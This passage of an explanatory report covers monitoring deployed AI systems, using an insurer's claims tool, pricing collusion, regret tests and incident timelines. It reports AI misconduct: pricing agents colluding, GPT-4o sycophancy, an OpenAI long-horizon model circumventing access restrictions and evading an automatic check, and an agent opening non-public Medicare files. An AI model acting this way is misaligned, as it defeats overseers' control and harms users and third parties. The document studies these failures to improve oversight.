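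Timing matters for all these methods because once a feedback loop has settled, the data stop changing and there is no drift to detect. If every patrol already goes to one district, next month's records will look much like this month's. The insurer should therefore start testing at release and occasionally audit clinics that the program would ignore.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Feedback loops become harder to predict when several systems respond to one another. The systems can produce emergent behaviour, which nobody specified and which appears only in use or when systems interact. Pricing software is the best-studied case. Suppose two sellers each set their software to maximise profit. If both programs learn that any price cut leads the other seller to cut its price too, cutting first brings little benefit. Prices can then stay above the competitive level without any agreement between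 the sellers.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen in simulated markets, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps updating its estimate of the profit from each. These programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, so it was unclear whether real sellers would use them.

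Language models remove some of these obstacles, because a seller can give one written instructions without training it for a particular market. Fish and colleagues studied collusion by such models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) cites experiments in which language-model agents raised profits at consumers' expense without being told to collude or communicating directly. In its own simulations, agents acting as sellers chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products between themselves. A regulator who looked only for matching prices could miss this division.

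Simulated agents face simplified customers and competitors, so these experiments show that collusion is possible but not how often it happens in real markets.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, because the researchers did not know which stations had bought the software. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

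Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because it expects higher profits anyway. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions at company headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at a single station.

In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply forecast demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In the 2020 working paper, they found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be an increase of about 2 cents.

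This pattern is hard to explain unless the software affected competition. But it doesn't show what the software learned, and the researchers inferred from the prices who had adopted it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, wrote more cautiously in a later summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

Margins rose only when both stations used the software, so testing a single station's software would not have revealed the problem. A regulator would have to compare markets. It could start with the same method, looking for abrupt changes in pricing behaviour and checking whether margins then rise in markets where every competitor has changed its pricing. It would need data on wholesale costs as well as pump prices.

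### The calibrated-regret test

High margins can have innocent causes, such as a shortage of land for new stations. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) therefore proposes checking whether a seller has passed up profits that a seller acting competitively would have taken. The measure is regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

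In this invented example, a rival charges €10 on half the days and €8 on the other half, and the seller always matches the rival's price. Each unit costs the seller €6.

| Seller's price | Profit when rival charges €10 | Profit when rival charges €8 | Average if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €400 (100 sold) | €40 (10 sold) | €220 |
| €9 | €480 (160 sold) | €120 (40 sold) | €300 |
| €8 | €360 (180 sold) | €200 (100 sold) | €280 |
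| €7 | €190 (190 sold) | €160 (160 sold) | €175 |

By matching, the seller makes €400 on some days and €200 on others, an average of €300. No single price would have earned more, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But if it had charged €9 every time it actually charged €10, the average would have been €340. Calibrated regret allows such replacements, one for each price the seller used:

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big],$$

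where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $u_t(p)$ is the profit at price $p$ in that round, and $\sigma$ is the rule that replaces one price with another. Here the regret is €40 a day. A seller that was competing should eventually have noticed that undercutting paid. A colluding one might hold back because it expects the rival to retaliate.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives another reason to choose the stricter measure. The paper shows that an opponent can manipulate a program that passes only the best-in-hindsight test into charging prices above the competitive level.

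### What the regulator needs besides prices

The regulator also needs sales figures and must estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. If the seller always matched its rival, its records contain no sales at €9 on a day when the rival charged €10. The original method therefore required pricing programs to give every permitted price some chance of use. Hartline and colleagues drop that requirement. They calculate the highest regret compatible with the data, called pessimistic calibrated regret, and pass the seller if it is low. A seller that rarely varies its prices may therefore fail because the regulator cannot rule out high regret from its records.

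Choosing the range of possible costs is another difficulty. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* treats a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its regret would be low for at least one cost within an agreed range. In the example, the regret disappears if each unit costs €7.33 instead of €6. The seller would pass if the range included both figures, so it has a reason to argue for a wide range. But with a narrow range, an honest seller with unusual costs could fail.

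The regulator also has to decide how long to wait. A new program makes mistakes while it learns, so some early regret is normal. The theory requires regret to shrink towards zero over time, but an audit covers a limited period and needs a fixed threshold.

Hartline and colleagues suggest treating the test as a per se rule, under which failing would itself be a violation. A regulator would then not have to prove that two programs had an "agreement". But a seller can fail because its software is poor, and it might reasonably object to a penalty for that. It might also fail because it avoided price cuts that would lead customers to stock up and buy less the next week, an effect the example leaves out.

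A more cautious regulator could use a failed test as grounds for an investigation. It could ask the seller to vary its prices at random by a few cents for a month and report its sales. That would supply some of the missing evidence about demand and show how rivals respond. A rival that quickly matches a price cut may be competing, so the regulator would still need to look at margins.

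## Watch language-model systems and agents for behaviour nobody specified

A regulator can calculate a pricing program's regret because the program produces only prices. Other systems write text or carry out whole tasks, and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. Suppose an assistant answers patients' questions about the insurer's decisions, sending 100,000 replies a month. The insurer later adds an agent, an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as searching files or sending emails, to collect missing documents from clinics.

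The original tool either approves or refuses, so the insurer can count its decisions and have clinicians check a sample. The assistant's written replies can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to count. It might give the wrong deadline, invent a medical reason for a refusal or tell a patient that she has no right to appeal, and an insurer that counted only wrong deadlines would miss the other two errors.

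The answers also vary between runs. If the assistant answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, a single run of a replay set has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The insurer would have to ask the question 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong answer.

An agent may cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable. Suppose the insurer lets its agent read a patient's file, write an email about a missing form and send it to the contact address on the request. If that address belongs to the patient's employer, the agent has revealed her diagnosis to her boss through three permitted steps. Naveed and colleagues warn that an agent's final answer may not show that it left work unfinished or reached a correct result through an unsafe action. The insurer therefore has to record the steps as well as the result.

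### From real use to new tests

Monitoring for unexpected behaviour starts with real use and works back to the tests:

1. Draw a random sample of replies or tasks.
2. Sort the sample with a classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, into categories such as "wrong deadline" or "no fault".
3. Have people sort some of the same cases without seeing the classifier's answers, and compare the two.
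4. Use software to group the odd cases that fit no category, then have someone read a few from each group and name what they have in common.
5. Add each new category to the classifier, and add examples of it to the tests that the next version must pass.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how the first four steps work on a large scale, and where they can mislead. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Claude itself rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers grouped similar calls. About 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

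These percentages depend on what is sampled. If the insurer samples calls, an agent that makes 200 calls per task will appear 200 times as often as one that finishes the same number of tasks with one call each. If the insurer wants to know what share of tasks go wrong, it should sample tasks.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading customers' data, so they checked the classifier against internal data where they could. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore probably too high. The classifier may also make errors on customers' agents that it doesn't make on internal ones.

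Anthropic also left out any group with too few calls or customers. This protects privacy, but it could hide a new fault that affects a single customer. The insurer holds its own records, so it can keep the small groups and let a few authorised staff read them.

Averages can hide new behaviour too. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. An agent has the most opportunity to do something unexpected during its longest stretches, so these deserve to be sampled at a higher rate, with weights to correct the overall figures.

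An insurer that buys a classifier should first test it on the insurer's own replies, because the shortage of evaluations that Naveed and colleagues found is especially severe for generative AI.

### A fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells patients that they can't appeal in one reply out of 10,000, or ten a month. The insurer's classifier catches 90% of these replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a typical month, it produces these results:

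| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other replies | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged reply really has the fault is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

A manager who used the share of flagged replies as the fault rate would report a rate of 1%, which is a hundred times too high. The number of flags would also be nearly useless for detecting change. If the fault became twice as common, the number would rise from 1,009 to 1,018, but chance alone typically moves it by about 32. A rise in the classifier's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 100 flags.

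The flags are still useful because they tell reviewers where to look. At two minutes each, reviewers could read all 1,009 in about 34 hours and would find nine faults. If they spent the same time each month on randomly chosen replies, they would find one fault in ten months. If the fault became twice as common, confirmed cases would rise from 9 to 18 a month, an increase that chance alone would produce in fewer than one month in 100.

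A second classifier can reduce the number of replies reviewers have to read. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, both will flag about 18 replies, eight of which have the fault. But two language models may well make the same mistake on the same sentence, so reviewers should occasionally read some of the replies that only one of them flags.

It is harder to find out how many faults the classifier misses. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged replies and find none with the fault, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 300 missed cases a month. The insurer can instead write 200 replies that contain the fault, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the classifier flags. This test only measures how well the classifier catches faults worded like the invented ones, so the insurer should add every real case it finds to the test set.

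### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing can also miss a common fault. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but it didn't require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Managers relied on the good test and trial results despite the testers' vague unease.

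The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's user trials also look at these ratings, so the trial figures partly measured what the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. Patients might likewise give a thumbs-up to an assistant that tells them they are certain to win their appeals.

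OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It later added that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but may have caused the problem together. A provider should therefore test the combined version even if each part has passed.

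The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Detection took only three days because the fault was obvious to users. If a system wrongly tells a patient that she can't appeal, the error could take longer to detect because she may believe it.

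OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy in its release tests and give more weight to testers' impressions. The insurer could similarly ask two experienced claims staff to read 50 replies a week and write down anything that bothers them, even if they can't name the fault. If both raise the same concern, the insurer can add it to the classifier as a new category.

### Forecasts from past conversations

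If a provider adds faults to its tests only after they happen, the tests can miss new ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for faults before release. The OpenAI researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A classifier then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. The researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts and compare them with the rates in real use after release.

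They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, released between August 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in seven (54%).

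The researchers also forecast rates for GPT-5.4. These are two of the better forecasts and two of the worst, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of using a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
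| Uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the last row, the forecast predicted a fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. When they removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

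On average, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that nothing would change, though it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a provider doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning that a rate may change than as an estimate of the new rate.

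The study has limitations. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the real rates, and later corrected some of the comparison figures. The same classifier produced both the forecasts and the real rates. If it misses half of all invented tool results, both figures will be too low, but the forecast will still look accurate.

A simulation is more convincing if its conversations resemble real ones, because a system may behave differently under observation than in use. When the researchers asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

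Rare faults are still hard to detect. The researchers searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and assumed they would find anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could reliably detect behaviours that occur at least once in about 35,000 conversations. One that occurs once in 10 million would probably not appear in the sample.

Outsiders can use the method without OpenAI's records. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The insurer has recent data of its own, so it could have each new version of its assistant answer 30,000 of last month's questions before release. That would give it a 95% chance of seeing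 a one-in-10,000 fault, provided reviewers or the classifier recognised it.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. Letting an unreleased agent send real emails could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using copies of the original files and records of past responses. They tested this on tasks from OpenAI's staff. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

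### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes early staff use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them publicly. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when blocked, so tests based on their behaviour gave no warning of this.

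In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, but the model then reached the same result through steps the check did not detect. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess the likely outcome of a sequence of actions, as well as whether each action is allowed.

Checking each step separately also causes too many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of 500 steps is

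$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. When OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

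OpenAI gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many actions the monitor missed. Its idea of low severity is also debatable, because one missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks, but that result depends on how much its monitor can detect.

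A provider may be unable to monitor sequences of actions for its customers. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. It can do this in its own product, Claude Code, where it later analysed about 400,000 sessions. The insurer should therefore number each of its agent's tasks and record every step under that number, including what data the agent read and who received anything it sent. A simple rule could then flag any task in which the agent reads a diagnosis and later writes to someone other than the patient or her clinic.

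People also supervise complex tasks less closely. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. New Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work as a whole, which a count of approvals would not measure.

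### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was looking for figures on medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent gained access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

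Even so, the delay was long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of these dates, in Australian time, from documents released to parliament. The date of the public announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
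| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency first see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

Some reports date the access to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, probably because they use American time.

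Only the first 54 days are detection delay. OpenAI found the incident by searching old records, not through a live alarm. The search was part of a review that OpenAI began after its agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face and others in July. Without those attacks, the June incident might have gone unnoticed. The GPT-4o fault was found in three days because millions of people were talking to the model, whereas nobody was reading what this agent did. The agent was also still in testing, so monitoring that began at public release would have missed the incident.

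A better detector would not have shortened the next two delays. The first was the 29 days between discovery and notice, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Another nine days then passed inside the government, partly because the email had gone to an inbox for tips from the public.

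Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The review covers billions of test and training runs. A 1% false-positive rate would produce ten million false flags per billion runs, far too many for people to read.

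The government's own systems had not detected the access, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The 54 days are therefore a poor guide to how long detection usually takes, because the figures leave out incidents that nobody has found. Suppose agents cause ten incidents on the same day, and the company finds six after 54 days but still hasn't found the other four after 150. The company's records show an average delay of 54 days, but the average for all ten is at least 92. Anyone who publishes a detection delay should also publish what share of the records they have searched.

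## Decide in advance what an alarm sets in motion

OpenAI took 29 days to report its agent's access to the Medicare site. A plan that specified whom to tell, and by when, might have shortened that delay.

The insurer also needs such a plan, because managers will be quicker to call an alarm false when acting on it is expensive, and more patients are wrongly refused while the managers argue. The board should therefore choose the responses, and the figures that trigger them, before the tool goes live.

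### Five responses

The triggers and costs here are invented. The CUSUM is the running score of the clinicians' verdicts.

| Response | When the insurer uses it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The CUSUM reaches 3 | About €5,000 of staff time |
| Add human review | Two weeks later, nobody has found a harmless cause | €120,000 a month for clinicians to read all 4,000 refusals before the letters go out |
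| Restrict use | The mistakes concern one treatment or group | €10 for each request that staff decide instead |
| Restore the old version | The old version makes fewer mistakes on the same requests | A few days' work, and the loss of any improvements |
| Stop | Nothing cheaper will contain the harm | €200,000 a month for staff to decide all 20,000 requests |

The insurer doesn't have to take these steps in order. If refusals double the day after an update, it should restore the old version at once and investigate afterwards. It can also restrict the system's use where mistakes would do the most harm. For example, staff could decide all requests for cancer drugs from the first alarm, because a wrong refusal can do irreversible harm.

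Each response, like each check, needs a named owner who has no stake in the result and can order the response without anyone else's approval. It also needs a deadline, because an investigation can otherwise last for months. In this plan, human review starts automatically after two weeks unless the medical director has written down a harmless cause.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that the insurer's only response is to stop the tool and have staff decide every request by hand. Staff make as many mistakes as the tool did at release, and an investigation takes a month to clear the tool after a false alarm. The average yearly cost of a threshold is then

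$$\frac{F}{T} + r\,D\,N\,V,$$

where $F$ is the cost of a false alarm (€200,000), $T$ the average number of years between false alarms, $r$ the number of real declines a year, $D$ the detection delay in months, $N$ the extra wrong refusals a month (200) and $V$ the harm of one wrong refusal. The board assumes one real decline every two years and sets $V$ at €500, over and above the price of the treatment. $T$ and $D$ are the CUSUM figures already worked out for each threshold.

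| Threshold | Extra wrong refusals before the alarm | False alarms, per year | Harm during the delay, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 420 | €130,000 | €105,000 | €235,000 |
| 4 | 620 | €42,000 | €155,000 | €197,000 |
| 5 | 820 | €15,000 | €205,000 | €220,000 |
| 6 | 1,020 | €5,000 | €255,000 | €260,000 |

A threshold of 4 is cheapest. For an investigation that costs €5,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of 3 or lower, so the insurer can draw two lines on one chart, a lower one for starting an investigation and an upper one for stopping the tool. After a real decline to 15%, the sum takes about a month to rise from the lower line to the upper one, which gives the investigator time to find a broken data feed before anyone switches off the tool. If human review is already protecting patients by then, the insurer can set the upper line higher.

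The result depends partly on how often real declines occur, which nobody knows for a new tool. If they came every year, 3 would be slightly better than 4, and if they came every five years, 5 would be best. The calculation also leaves out patients who wait longer while staff work through the requests by hand.

The choice of $V$ matters most, and the insurer's finance department should not make it, because the insurer saves money when an alarm comes late. An average treatment costs the insurer €2,000, so the 620 extra wrong refusals at a threshold of 4 would save it up to €1.2 million.

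The price a board puts on a wrong refusal also applies in ordinary months. In such a month, about 240 of the 800 refusals just below the line are wrong. Clinicians could read all 800 for €24,000, or €100 for each wrong refusal they prevent. A board that values preventing a wrong refusal at €500 should start these reviews now, without waiting for an alarm.

### Restoring the old version

A rollback helps only if the new version of the system caused the problem. If a new clinical guideline has made 400 more refusals wrong, the old version will probably refuse the same patients. The insurer can check by running both versions on the same cases.

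The insurer should also rehearse restoring the earlier version of its system. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and an insurer that has never tried may discover only in an emergency that the old version needs a list of drug codes that someone has deleted. Before it switches, the insurer should save a copy of the faulty version with all its settings. Without that copy, nobody can rerun the disputed decisions later.

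### Patients already refused

Fixing the tool does not help the people it has already refused. Suppose four months pass between the tool's decline and its repair, including the weeks clinicians need to reach their verdicts. The tool refuses 16,000 requests in that time, and 2,400 of the refusals are wrong. The decline caused only 800 of those, but the other 1,600 patients have an equal claim to treatment.

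Rereading all 16,000 files would take clinicians about 5,300 hours and cost €480,000. If the investigation traces the extra mistakes to one laboratory's results, and the case records show that 1,200 refusals relied on those results, clinicians could reread just those files in 400 hours. They would find most of the 800 extra mistakes but few of the other 1,600.

The insurer also has to decide how far back to look, because the decline began before the alarm. The last time the CUSUM was at zero is a rough estimate of when the decline began, and the insurer should look a month or two further back in case that estimate is late.

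The insurer should then reopen these cases without waiting for appeals, since most refused patients never appeal, and start with patients whose condition may be getting worse. Some patients will have paid for the treatment themselves and are owed a refund. Others can no longer benefit from it and may have a claim for compensation. If the plan commits the insurer to pay for all this, the insurer also saves much less money when an alarm comes late.

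### A new baseline after the repair

After a repair, the old figures no longer show what to expect from the tool. Suppose the repaired tool wrongly refuses 7% instead of 10%. A chart designed to tell 10% from 15% would not flag a later return to 10%, although that would mean 120 more wrong refusals a month. Measuring the new rate to within 2 points takes about 625 reviews, or nearly eight months of ordinary sampling. The insurer should plan to do those reviews straight after the repair, when it knows least about the tool.

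The emergency measures also distort the figures. While clinicians correct refusals before the letters go out, the insurer has to count the tool's original decisions, not the final ones. If staff take over decisions on knee operations, the tool's error rate may fall only because it no longer decides the hard cases.

Repeated repairs can also let standards slip. If three repairs leave the tool at 11%, 12% and 13%, and each figure becomes the new baseline, no chart will show a decline. The board should keep the original 10% on record and require its own approval for any higher baseline.

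### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act (European Commission online copy, as amended in July 2026) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data must allow providers to check that their systems still meet the Act's requirements. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems. Under the Act, the purpose of this post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

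The provider must base this work on a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*).

The main duties for high-risk systems also start later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

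It is less clear whether the monitoring duty is also postponed. The new dates apply to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. According to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, anything without its own date applies from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists both articles as applicable since that day to certain Annex I products. But the requirements that providers must check under Article 72 have been postponed, as have most of the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to monitor yet.

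Article 73 covers serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* has the provider report to the authority of the country where the incident happened, as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, are:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

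The first report may be incomplete, so missing details don't justify a delay. The 29 days in the Medicare case would have exceeded all three limits if the article had applied. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities, which is another reason to save a copy before a rollback. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

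The law required the European Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it seems not to have appeared by early October.

Reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that looks less carefully will have fewer deadlines to meet. A slow rise in wrong refusals from 10% to 15% might also never produce a single event that anyone reports under Article 73. It would appear only in the data collected under Article 72, which does not require the provider to publish the results or tell the patients.

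### Pre-agreed changes, five-second alerts and bank models

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree on some updates with it in advance. Its final guidance on how to do this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the December 2024 version, a plan sets out the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker can then release each covered update without a new application, although other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

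The insurer's regulator could borrow the idea by agreeing in advance that the provider may move the refusal line anywhere between 58 and 62, as long as clinicians then find no more than 10% of refusals wrong in a sample of 865. The provider could then start that repair on the same day as an alarm. But testing updates under a change plan does not show how a device performs between them. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on measuring AI devices in real use, but the request imposes no duty on anyone.

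Firms that trade by algorithm have much less time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires their monitoring to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. A companion regulation published on EUR-Lex sets the same limit for trading venues, and its stated reason is that slower alerts would not be effective. This limit applies only to the alert, and the firm must then act as soon as possible.

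Before an algorithm goes live, the firm limits the number of instruments it may trade, the number of venues it may use, and the size of its orders and positions. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at once, and to identify which algorithm sent each one. It must also test whether it can reach the people with authority to act outside trading hours. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, the activity is monitored by both the trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to the trader.

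An insurer has to wait for clinicians to find wrong refusals, so the rules on limits, contacts and independent staff would suit it better than the time limit.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced a stricter letter from 2011, SR 11-7. The new guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring whether the model still performs as expected. This applies to bought models too, even when the seller keeps the code secret. If errors stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

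However, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both.

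| Rule | What the firm measures | Who sees it | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Performance and continued compliance, and serious incidents | The provider, and the authorities after a serious incident | Corrective action |
| FDA change plans | Whether a planned update passes the agreed tests | The FDA reviews the plan, and the maker runs the tests | The maker cannot use the plan to release the update |
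| EU trading rules | Orders, breaches of limits and signs of disorderly trading | The trader and an independent risk team, and the authorities if they suspect market abuse | Remedial action, including withdrawal from the market if necessary |
| US bank guidance | Model outputs against real outcomes | Mainly the bank | The bank considers changing the model |

The trading rules come closest to setting the response in advance. The bank guidance lets each bank choose both the threshold and the response, so a bank that dislikes an alarm can redefine it.

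### Evidence that monitoring leads to correction

Several of the cases above ended in a correction. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after the pilot, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic repaired its servers. These cases show that monitoring can lead to correction, but not how often it does, because an alarm that a company ignored would rarely become public.

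Zou's study of air pollution is stronger evidence because it compares the same places with and without monitoring. Monitoring backed by penalties apparently reduced pollution by only about 2%, and only on the monitored days.

Findings do not always lead to action. State auditors found potential violations of New York City's hiring law, but the city would not commit to a full investigation of them.

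Results can improve clearly after an alarm even if the correction had no effect. Suppose the insurer investigates whenever clinicians find 12 wrong refusals in a month, and one month they find 12 by chance. The medical director retrains the staff, and the next month's count is 8. It would probably have been about 8 without the training, because nothing was wrong. The insurer can tell whether a correction worked only if it compares several months of new counts with the baseline, or makes the correction in some randomly chosen teams before the others.

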